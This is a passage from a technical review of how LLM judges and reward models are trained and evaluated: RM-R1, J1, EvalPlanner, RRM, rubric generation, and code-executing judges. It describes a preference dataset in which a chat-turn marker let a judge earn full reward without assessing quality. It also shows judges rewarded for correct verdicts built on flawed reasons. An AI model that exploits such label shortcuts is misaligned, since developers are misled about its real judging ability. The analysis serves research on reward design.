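Labels can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Chen, Li and colleagues found this problem in one portion of Skywork's preference data, which was mostly mathematics and code and made up about 30% of the set. Every rejected answer in that portion contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and no accepted answer did. A judge could have earned the full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker. The researchers removed that portion before training RM-R1.

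The choice between 1/0 and +1/−1 rewards should make no difference under GRPO. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts in training the 8B version of J1, its score rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs on following detailed instructions. If they used the standard GRPO formula, both changes are random variation between training runs. Small differences between variants in any of these papers may also be noise.

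### Borrowed reasoning and plans

A model with little practice in judging may rarely write useful reasoning, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to reward. RM-R1 therefore uses distillation first, training the judge to imitate reasoning from stronger models. It also instructs the judge to classify each question as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning question, the judge solves the problem before looking for the better answer. For a chat question, it writes a weighted list of criteria.

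Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first set of training examples, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues gave the incorrect ones to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdicts and had it write new reasoning to match. Because o3 knew each verdict before it wrote the reasoning, a judge that imitates these corrected examples may learn to justify a verdict as much as to reach one.

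How much the imitation stage, distillation, helps depends on the kind of question. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the untrained 32B model scored 86.3%, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 94.4%. Adding the instructions on criteria and sorting raised it to 96.3%, but adding distillation then lowered it to 95.2%. Distillation helped mainly on ordinary chat, where it raised the score from 92.3% to 95.3%. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but this fits the overall average better than the results on questions of correctness. They also found that a 14B judge trained without distillation became unstable late in training.

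EvalPlanner separates deciding how to judge from doing it. It first writes a plan based on the question, then carries out the plan on the two answers, and then gives a verdict. For the iodine question, a plan might be to confirm the half-life, count the half-lives in 30 days, compute the remaining activity and compare. If *z* is the plan, *e* its execution and *y* the verdict on answers *a* and *b* to question *x*, Saha and colleagues write the chance of a verdict as

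*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ_z Σ_e *p*(*y* | *e*, *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*e* | *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*z* | *x*)

The last term contains no answers. The model wrote each plan in the training data without seeing the two answers, so that it couldn't tailor the plan to favor one of them.

For each question they sampled five plans and eight executions per plan, four for each order of the answers. The model first learned to imitate one randomly chosen correct output per question. It then went through two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred output was one that reached the correct verdict, and the rejected output was one that didn't. The second round used new questions and new outputs from the improved judge. With 22,000 pairs, training in two rounds gave 93.9% on RewardBench, compared with 92.5%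 for training in one round.

Saha and colleagues say this optimizes both the plans and the executions. But in the dataset they define, the two outputs in a DPO pair share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels in DPO's objective. DPO therefore directly trains only the execution. Plans can improve only indirectly, for example because good plans lead to more correct outputs for the imitation stage to copy.

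Judges seemed to do better when they could choose their own kind of plan. In a smaller experiment, unrestricted plans scored 86.8% on RewardBench, against 83.9% for plans limited to a list of criteria and 84.8% for plans limited to a list of verification questions. Planning as a separate step looks less important under reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers. Its accuracy was 58.9% when told to plan first and 59.2% when given a general instruction to think.

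J1 and EvalPlanner use the same pairs. On PPE's correctness pairs, J1 scored 72.9% at 70B and 59.2% at 8B, while EvalPlanner scored 70.2% and 52.8%. The 8B EvalPlanner did worse than the model it was trained from, which scored 54.7%. One likely reason for J1's advantage is that its training method, GRPO, keeps sampling from the current judge, while EvalPlanner's, DPO, uses outputs collected before each round.

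Other methods combine these elements. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a large model write several analyses of each pair, kept only those with correct verdicts, and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They also added a separate loss on the token that gives the verdict. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) started with a small set of curated examples, then tried two forms of reinforcement learning, one on stored examples that a critic model had sorted and one on fresh outputs with a rule-based reward.

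Some of the gain in all these projects comes from the labels rather than the reasoning. RRM tests this with a second judge, trained on the same data and base models to give its verdict directly. Training to reason evidently helps most on questions that require reasoning. On those questions in RewardBench, the 7B judge scored 90.0% with reasoning and 79.5% without, and the 32B judge scored 98.3% and 90.9%. The direct judge did better on some other questions, including safety at 7B (85.5% against 80.7%), and the overall scores differed by only 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B.

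### Order, scores and votes

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't prevent a judge from favoring the first answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tried three remedies on J1. They trained it on both orders of every pair, gave the reward only when it judged both orders correctly, and trained a pointwise version. The pointwise version scores each answer separately but still learns from pairs. Both of its outputs earn a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score, so nobody has to define what each score means.

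The table gives the 8B judges' results on PPE's correctness pairs, in percent. The last column is the average accuracy over the two orders or, for the pointwise judge, the accuracy if ties are broken at random.

| Judge | Position-consistent accuracy | Reversals or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| J1, one order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 58.0 |
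| J1, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| J1, reward only if both orders correct | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |

Position-consistent accuracy rises by 15 points from the second row to the last, while average accuracy stays at 58–59%. The gain comes from more consistent verdicts, not from better recognition of the correct answer, as with the lead of Skywork's reward model over its pairwise judge. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on a later poster for *J1* that a judge trained on both tasks together outperforms either specialized version.

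After training, a developer can improve a judge's verdicts by sampling several outputs for the same pair and taking the most common verdict. If each output is independently correct with probability 0.6, a majority of five is correct 68% of the time. This rises to 94% at 0.8 and falls to 32% at 0.4. Voting therefore reduces random errors, but it makes errors more likely on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong.

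The gains from voting suggest that judges repeat many of their remaining errors across votes. With 32 votes, accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs rose from 72.9% to 73.7% for J1-70B and from 59.2% to 61.9% for J1-8B. On the three PPE subjects that RRM's developers used, five votes raised RRM-32B's accuracy from 80.7% to 81.7%.

Averaging scores is the pointwise judge's equivalent of voting. Averaging over 32 samples raised the pointwise J1-70B from 65.0% to 74.8%. Most of that gain comes from breaking ties. The judge had given equal scores to 13.7% of pairs, and settling those by coin toss would have raised it to about 72%.

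RRM can use extra computation in two ways. The first is to collect more verdicts in parallel. RRM compares only two answers at a time, so choosing the best of eight takes a tournament. A knockout needs 7 matches. A full round robin needs 28, and an Elo system (the rating method used in chess) turns the results into a score for each answer. The judge can also vote several times on each match. When RRM-32B chose among eight solutions to MATH problems, the chosen solution was correct 90.0% of the time with a plain knockout and 90.5% with Elo ratings and eight votes per match. The second way is sequential, with the judge writing more before it decides. RRM's developers capped the length of its reasoning at various limits and found that accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at all three model sizes.

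### What a correct verdict leaves open

These rewards depend on the final choice, and in JudgeLRM's case also on the format and the scores. They don't test whether the reasons are true or whether the verdict follows from them. Output 3 in the iodine example would earn the full reward for praising the explanation.

RM-R1's own showcase includes a verdict that matches the label but rests partly on a flawed reason. Asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge gave accuracy the highest weight and picked the answer labeled as better. A version trained without distillation had chosen the other answer for its clear organization. But RM-R1 also argued that vision loss isn't typical of the disease, even though retinal damage is a well-known complication that can cause it. Because the verdict matched the label, this output would have earned +1 in training.

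*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures the problem with "rationale consistency", or how closely a judge's reasons agree with those of human evaluators. Training on verdicts alone lowered it. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were correct gave 37% consistency, compared with 25% under the usual reward, but most of the reasons still didn't match. The measure also treats human reasons as the standard, although people miss factual errors too, and a judge may have a valid reason that no human gave.

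*Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes DECERT, a related method that assesses whether the argument gives valid and well-supported grounds for the verdict, without comparing it with a reference explanation. Training still ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones, and among outputs with the same correct verdict, it ranks the better-argued one higher. In the iodine group, outputs 1 and 2 would rank above output 3. On a hard question, however, assessing the argument may be no easier than judging the original pair.

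A correct verdict is enough for ranking two models, even if the judge's reasons are flawed. But flawed reasoning that happened to work on the training pairs may fail when the judge faces unfamiliar questions.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

Developers train a judge on answers from existing models, then use it on answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this affects accuracy. They collected answers to mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro questions from four weaker, mostly older models and five stronger, mostly newer ones. On the mathematics problems, the weaker group was right 17–26% of the time and the stronger group 42–50%. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. They trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters by imitation, by DPO or by both, and measured position-consistent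 accuracy.

On mathematics, all nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers mostly did better on those than on the weaker models' answers, so familiarity explains part of the drop. Stronger models might also make subtler mistakes. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on those answers.

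Continuing to train the old judge on new answers often worked about as well as starting again. The table shows the results for DPO on mathematics, in percentage points.

| Judge | Old judge: change from older to newer answers | Retrained judge's lead over the old judge, on newer answers | Retrained judge's lead over the continued judge, on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
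| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new answers. Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on training questions paired with new answers to their accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind. In mathematics, accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, and the largest model had the largest drops. A plausible explanation is that the judges had partly memorized the solutions, so they could recognize the correct answer to a familiar question without checking it. Imitation generally led to smaller drops than DPO, though DPO judges gained more from retraining.

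The study doesn't include judges trained by reinforcement learning, so its figures may not apply to J1, RRM or RM-R1. There is some reason to expect those judges to hold up better. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning as ways to train image judges, using only tasks with one image at a time. When asked to choose between two images, the judge trained by imitation struggled, while the one trained by reinforcement learning adapted well. The test changed the format but kept familiar kinds of task, so it doesn't show that a judge can recognize a stronger model's mistakes. RRM's checkable training pairs came from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, whose errors are probably easier to find than those of the models that developers now want to judge.

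## How much of the gap does reasoning close, and on which questions?

J1, RRM and similar judges learn to reason specifically about pairs of answers. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained general models to reason at length about any problem, and Tan and colleagues tried several of these as judges on JudgeBench. They used the same prompt as for GPT-4o, which asks the judge to answer the question itself first, so differences in instructions can't explain the results. Other settings differed slightly. Most judges could write up to 4,096 tokens, with one extension if they had not reached a verdict, but OpenAI's o1 models may not have kept to that limit.

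The table gives position-consistent accuracy in percent on the 350 GPT-4o pairs. It includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as non-reasoning models for comparison.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
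| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

GPT-4o is a low baseline because JudgeBench selected these pairs to be hard for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer baseline. At high effort, o3-mini judged 58 more pairs correctly than Claude did: 23 on reasoning, 15 on coding, 12 on mathematics and 8 on knowledge. At medium effort, it judged the same number of knowledge pairs correctly as Claude, and slightly fewer than GRM-Gemma, the scalar reward model with two billion parameters.

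The three rows for o3-mini are better evidence than a comparison between two models, which differ in more than how long they reason. Only the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, changes across these rows. The next table counts the pairs o3-mini failed.

| Category | Pairs | Failed at low effort | Failed at high effort | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
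| Knowledge | 154 | 57 | 50 | 12% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 9 | 7 | 22% |
| Coding | 42 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 350 | 103 | 67 | 35% |

The judge got only two more mathematics pairs right, but it had initially failed on only nine. Most of the 57 initial failures on knowledge pairs remained. At high reasoning effort, knowledge pairs made up three quarters of o3-mini's remaining failures, though they are less than half of the test.

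The coding result reverses a weakness of the 2024 judges, which were all worse at judging programs than at writing them. A judge that reasons at length can trace each program by hand on several inputs, which is probably why it finds the input on which one fails. With only 42 pairs, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%.

### Why knowledge pairs gained less

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy by 4.5 points on knowledge pairs and 20.4 points on reasoning pairs. Some of that difference could be chance. If exactly one of the two settings was right on 20% of knowledge pairs, the margin on their gain is ±7.0 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 11 points. Even if that share was 40% for reasoning pairs, the margin on their gain is ±11.9 points, so they clearly improved, and very probably by more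 than the knowledge pairs did.

A larger test shows a similar difference. Whitehouse and colleagues ran J1 on PPE's 12,700 correctness pairs, once with a single verdict and once with the majority of 32 verdicts, which is another way to use more computation with the same judge. Voting raised J1-8B's accuracy by 6.6 points on MATH problems, but by only 1.9 on questions from MMLU-Pro, which is also the source of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. For J1-70B, the gains were 2.1 and 0.9 points.

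Wrong labels might lower the knowledge scores, but too few labels are doubtful to explain most of the failures. A judge that reasons correctly about a mislabeled pair is still marked wrong. In Li and colleagues' single-order test, GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label on 24 of the 350 pairs. Even if all 24 were knowledge pairs with bad labels, and o3-mini failed every one, 26 of its 50 failures would remain. There may be more doubtful pairs, since GPT-6 Astra could have matched some arbitrary labels by chance, but o3-mini would have matched some of those too, so they would not all be among its failures.

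Missing facts are a more likely cause, as in the second version of the iodine pair. Reasoning may help a judge recall a stored fact or detect that a claim contradicts other stored facts, but the judge can't derive an arbitrary reference value or the wording of a statute by reasoning.

If missing facts are the main limit on knowledge pairs, larger models should have an advantage there that they don't have elsewhere, because they generally store more facts. At high effort, o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, beat o1-preview by 10 points on reasoning and 14 on coding, but by only 1.3 points, or two pairs, on knowledge. We would expect this pattern if o3-mini reasoned better but knew less. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

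The "knowledge" category also contains many questions that require calculation, such as the pair about the capacity of a noisy channel. With 11 pairs per discipline, mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering alone supply 44 of the 154. If those 44 had gained as much from extra effort as the reasoning pairs did, they would have added nine correct verdicts, whereas the whole category gained seven. The results are therefore consistent with extra effort helping on calculation but not on recall, though confirming this would require scores by discipline.

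Faulty reasoning probably also explains some of the remaining failures. In the expert review that Chen presented, about half of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro came from reasoning or miscalculation. If those errors are typical of the knowledge pairs, about half of GPT-4o's failures there had the same causes, but o3-mini at high effort failed on only a third fewer pairs than GPT-4o (50 against 76).

### What training a judge adds to its base model

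Whitehouse and colleagues used the same 350 pairs to compare J1 with the Llama models it was trained from and with two other kinds of reasoning judge built on those models, EvalPlanner and DeepSeek's distilled Llamas. DeepSeek trained the distilled Llamas to imitate 800,000 pieces of reasoning, mostly on general problems rather than judging. A judge gets a pair right only if it picks the correct answer in both orders.

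| Judge | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, without further training | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 |

J1 gained 9.7 points over its base model at 8B and 11.4 at 70B. The distilled models got six fewer pairs right than the plain ones at 8B and nine fewer at 70B, both within sampling error. Learning to write long reasoning evidently wasn't enough to make a Llama a better judge under this rule.

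On PPE's correctness pairs, which the judges saw in only one order, the distilled models beat the plain Llamas by 3.7 points at 8B and 5.4 at 70B, and J1 beat the distilled models by only 0.8 and 1.8 points. On JudgeBench, where both orders count, J1 beat the distilled models by 11.5 and 14.0 points. The two benchmarks use different pairs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of J1's advantage over other reasoning models comes from giving the same verdict in both orders, as J1-8B's results on PPE also indicated.

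The 8B gain also depends on the prompt. With the prompt that asks the model for its own answer first, Tan and colleagues got 40.9% from the same untrained Llama 3.1 8B, only 1.1 points below the trained J1-8B. Their scoring is a little more lenient because it gives credit for one correct verdict and one tie, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference between 32.3% and 40.9%. Still, a developer with only the untrained model could apparently get most of J1-8B's score by changing the instructions and allowing ties. DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher in Tan and colleagues' test (73.1%) than in Whitehouse and colleagues' (68.9%).

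At 8B, other training data helped more than J1's reinforcement learning. Skywork's pairwise judge, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B, scored 53.4%, 11 points more than J1-8B. It never declared a tie, so its score is the same under both scoring rules. Skywork fine-tuned it on a mixture of public and proprietary examples of judging, while J1 trained on only 22,000 synthetic pairs. At 70B, J1 scored higher than Skywork, 60.0% to 57.4%, though J1 started from a newer Llama.

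The gains also varied by subject. The next table shows how many percentage points J1 gained over its base model on four parts of PPE. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MBPP-Plus contains short programming problems.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | 9.3 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| J1-70B | 6.9 | 4.7 | 12.9 | 6.4 |

At 70B, J1 gained nearly twice as much on MATH as on MMLU-Pro, which looks like another effect of the knowledge shortfall, but at 8B it gained more on MMLU-Pro. The larger gain on MATH at 70B may also reflect J1's training data, since all its training pairs with checkable answers came from MATH.

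RRM-32B and RM-R1-32B have higher published JudgeBench scores (76.0% and 78.4%) than J1-70B (60.0%), but these scores can't be safely compared unless they use the same scoring rule. Showing each pair in only one order, for example, would have added about nine points to the Skywork judges' scores. The models' starting points also differ, since RRM-32B's base model already reasoned at length. Measuring what judge training added would require that base model's score with the same prompt and scoring rule.

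### Scores in late 2026

In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues reported JudgeBench scores for 21 open models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Their study is mainly about why judges disagree on matters of taste, and JudgeBench is one of its 17 datasets. They pooled the pairs written by GPT-4o with those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 617 in total, and held back 154 for testing. The judges saw each pair in only one order when giving their overall verdicts, and a verdict that the program couldn't read counted as wrong.

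The table shows about half of the judges. The last column gives the accuracy after "reweighting", which replaces the judge's own verdict with one calculated from its answers to narrower questions.

| Judge | Total parameters | Own verdict (%) | After reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 89.6 | 75.3 |
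| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30 billion | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32 billion | 60.4 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7 billion | 50.6 | 66.9 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier position-consistent scores, but they give a range for what each judge would score under the two-order rule. Kimi-K3 was wrong on 10 of 154 pairs, or 6.5%. If it never reverses its verdict when the order changes, it would score 93.5%. If all its errors came from pairs on which it does reverse, it would reverse on 13% of pairs and score 87%. Both figures are above the 80.9% of o3-mini at high effort, even though Kimi-K3's test included Claude's pairs, on which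 GPT-4o and Claude both scored lower. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a much wider range, from 43% to 71%.

Knowledge pairs make up about half of the pooled set, so the test should contain about 77 of them. Even if all ten of Kimi-K3's errors were on those pairs, it would have judged 87% of them correctly, against 67.5% for o3-mini. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the original labels 24 times, so it must have matched the label on at least 84% of the 154 knowledge pairs. The best models have therefore closed most of the knowledge shortfall of early 2025, at least on these questions.

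It is less clear whether they did so by knowing more or by reasoning better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, scores rose from 48.1% with 0.8 billion parameters to 81.2% with 4 billion and 88.3% with 27 billion, but rose no further with 122 billion (88.3%) or 397 billion (85.7%). If stored facts were the main limit, the largest models should have scored highest. But the two largest use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and a score near 88% has a margin of about ±5 points on 154 pairs. The 4-billion model's total is weak evidence of how much it knows, since all 29 of its errors could be on knowledge pairs, which would make its accuracy on those pairs about 62%.

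DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.4%, ten points below a model about 400 times smaller. One plausible reason is that it gave its verdicts without reasoning at length first. It scored within two points of Llama-4-Maverick, which isn't a reasoning model, on PPE's correctness pairs (63.0% and 62.8%) and on RM-Bench (62.6% and 61.5%), another test in which the content of the answers should decide. Kimi-K3 scored 80.9% and 83.6% on the same two tests. V4-Pro did much better on matters of taste, where it came close to Kimi-K3 on several datasets. The 71.4% may therefore understate how well V4-Pro can judge.

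The distilled DeepSeek models probably have a different problem. All three scored about 40% on an instruction-following dataset, where choosing at random would give 50%, likely because many of their outputs ended without a readable choice between the two answers. The column therefore reflects differences in set-up as well as ability, and its highest scores are more informative than its lowest.

### Why combining narrower judgments often lowers the score

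To reweight a judge, Cao and colleagues first asked it to compare the two answers on 87 attributes, one at a time. The attributes range from warmth and verbosity to factual accuracy and the correctness of the final answer. They asked each question in both orders and used the result only if the judge named the same answer both times. This gives a list *d* with +1 for each attribute on which answer A has more, −1 where B has more, and 0 where the judge was inconsistent or saw no difference. They then fitted one weight per attribute to the dataset's labels:

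Pr(A is the labeled winner) = *σ*(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *b* is a constant. The reweighted verdict is the answer with the higher probability, and reweighting doesn't change the judge.

Reweighting raised average accuracy across the 17 datasets and 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%, but on JudgeBench it lowered the average from 73.2% to 70.9%. Twelve judges lost accuracy there and nine gained. Every judge that started above 69% got worse except Muse-Glimmer-30B, and every judge that started below 69% got better except Gemma-3-27B.

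A strong judge's own verdict on these pairs usually depends on one discovery, such as that an answer treats the channel's output power as the signal power. Once the judge has found that error, it doesn't matter which answer is warmer or more detailed. Reweighting keeps the discovery only where it affects a few attributes, such as the correctness of the final answer, and adds dozens of mostly irrelevant ones. The judge also has to find the error again in each separate comparison.

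The attributes carry little information on JudgeBench because both answers come from the same model and have similar style and length. When two judges chose the same winner on a JudgeBench pair, both gave a consistent answer about a given attribute only 15.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% on RewardBench. The weights were also hard to estimate. Cao and colleagues had 463 training pairs for 87 weights, about five per weight. When they fitted weights to judges' own verdicts on separate halves of the JudgeBench data, the two sets correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.78 on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences.

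Reweighting helped by an average of 7.8 points on PPE's correctness pairs, which seems to contradict this explanation, but style was a strong clue to the correct answer there. The more verbose answer was the labeled winner only 27% of the time, so a set of weights could gain accuracy by favoring the shorter one. The largest gain, 29.4 points on RM-Bench, has a similar source, because Cao and colleagues used only pairs with a plain correct answer and an elaborate, formatted incorrect one. JudgeBench has no such shortcut in length.

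Weak judges have less accuracy to lose. If a judge's own verdict is little better than a guess, 174 short comparisons may catch an error it missed in one reading, and some of its random mistakes will cancel out. The calculation also produces a choice where the judge failed to give a readable one. This would explain why the three distilled DeepSeek models improved the most, by 12 to 16 points.

### Can better instructions do the same work?

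Criteria written for a specific question should suit correctness better than 87 general attributes. Shen, Qiu and colleagues used such criteria in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (February 2026) to raise GPT-4o's accuracy on the 350 JudgeBench pairs from 55.6% to 73.3% without training. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same by reasoning. If instructions alone could do this, some of the credit given to reasoning models might belong to better prompts.

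The method, called recursive rubric decomposition, builds a rubric (a list of criteria) from eight sample answers to the question, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reads them and writes an initial list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. If more than two sample answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers from bad ones, so GPT-4o splits it into finer ones. Two filters then remove criteria that repeat others and criteria that favor the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over GPT-4o's. The process repeats until it has rejected 15 proposed criteria. On JudgeBench, this expands the list from about 7 criteria to about 20.

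The judge then checks both answers against every criterion, and the answer with the higher weighted total wins. Shen and colleagues set the weights to avoid double-counting criteria that measure nearly the same thing.

They justify the method with an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, there are *m* equally weighted criteria. Each leans toward the better answer by an average of *μ*, with random variation *σ*², and any two have correlation *ρ* in their errors. Then

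Pr(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−*mμ*² / (2*σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]))

If the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), every added criterion lowers this limit. If *ρ* is 0.3, 20 criteria are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more never exceeds the equivalent of 3.3. The result also requires *μ* to be positive, meaning that each criterion must favor the better answer more often than not. When a comparison is decided by correctness, that is hard to ensure without some idea of which answer is right. A model that misunderstands the channel question could write several criteria that all reward using 2 as the signal power. The filter against weak models might not catch them, because GPT-4o makes the same mistake.

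Shen and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the sample answers matter more than the form of the instructions. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with different kinds of criteria.

| How the criteria were written | Sample answers from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | – | 55.6 |
| In one pass | None | 42.9 |
| In one pass | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 |
| Recursively | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 |
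| Recursively | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 |
| Recursively | GPT-4o | 62.3 |
| Recursively | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3 |

GPT-4o was a much worse judge when given criteria written from the question alone. One likely reason is that both answers in a JudgeBench pair meet general requirements such as "shows the calculation", so their total scores are often equal or differ for reasons unrelated to correctness.

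The full method gained 17.7 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied sample answers, but only 6.7 when they all came from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and a much better solver than GPT-4o, so its answers often contain the correct result, which a criterion can then state. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o expert solutions and found that it uses this kind of help well. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from Gemini's reasoning about the question before GPT-4o began to judge.

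Access to good answers doesn't fully explain the gain. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.4% without criteria and 56.0% with criteria that it wrote in one pass from the same GPT-4o and Gemini answers. It reached 64.8% with the recursive method, so the sample answers helped Llama only after repeated splitting and filtering. Shen and colleagues didn't include a baseline in which the judge sees Gemini's answers but no criteria, which would separate the effect of the answers from that of the criteria more clearly.

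Instructions alone don't explain the 6.7 points that GPT-4o gained with its own sample answers either. The samples give it several attempts at a question that it answers inconsistently, much as voting does. Checking each answer separately also keeps the order of the answers from affecting the verdict, which helps if the 55.6% baseline required consistent verdicts in both orders. Shen and colleagues chose the stopping point of 15 rejections after trying four values on JudgeBench itself, but the choice had little effect, since the other three values gave between 71.4% and 73.1%.

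Cao and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of how much instructions help. They gave four judges written criteria based on the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's labels. The criteria raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points across the 17 datasets, most of which concern preferences. The effect of splitting a judgment into criteria depends on the task. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), when completeness matters, judges that score a whole answer with a detailed rubric do better than judges that check one small criterion at a time, because separate checks make it harder to notice what an answer leaves out.

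## Do code execution and other checking tools help more than reasoning alone?

The reasoning judges described so far do all their checking in text, where they can miscount letters or multiply incorrectly without detecting the error. A program counts and multiplies exactly. So far, code execution has helped judges most when a short program can settle the comparison, for example by doing a calculation or checking a formatting rule. Instructing a model to use tools, without training it to do so, has barely raised its JudgeBench score. Training a model to use tools has raised the score, though some of that gain probably comes from the training rather than the tools.

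### How TIR-Judge works

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges at Google to write and run Python while they reason. They call the judges TIR-Judge, after "tool-integrated reasoning". At each step *k*, the judge *J* writes some reasoning *r* and a program *c*. An interpreter *I* runs the program, and its output *o* joins the text that the judge reads before continuing:

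(*r*ₖ, *c*ₖ) ~ *J*(*x* ⊕ *s*ₖ₋₁),  *o*ₖ = *I*(*c*ₖ),  *s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *r*ₖ ⊕ *c*ₖ ⊕ *o*ₖ

Here *x* is the question with its candidate answers, *s*ₖ is everything produced up to step *k*, and ⊕ means "followed by". The loop ends when the judge gives its verdict. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message.

In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, written all in capitals and with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted the Os in each answer and tested whether the answer was entirely in capitals. The program counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B, but B failed the capitals test because it contained lowercase words such as "remember". TIR-Judge chose A, the correct answer.

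Qwen3-8B, the model this judge was trained from, did the same task in text and got almost every step wrong. It counted one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It totalled its counts for A as 23, although they sum to 26, and its counts for B as 20. It also marked B as all in capitals. It then chose B for having more Os, although by its own figures B had fewer.

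Code suits this task unusually well because a few lines can test the requirements on which the two answers differ. It would help less with JudgeBench's noisy-channel question, where a program can do the calculation but the judge still has to work out which signal power to enter.

### What the training rewards

TIR-Judge learns by a variant of GRPO, the method that compares several outputs for the same pair. The reward depends on the verdict, the format and the code:

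*R* = *R*c × (0.1 + 0.9 · **1**[*R*t = 1 and *R*f = 1])

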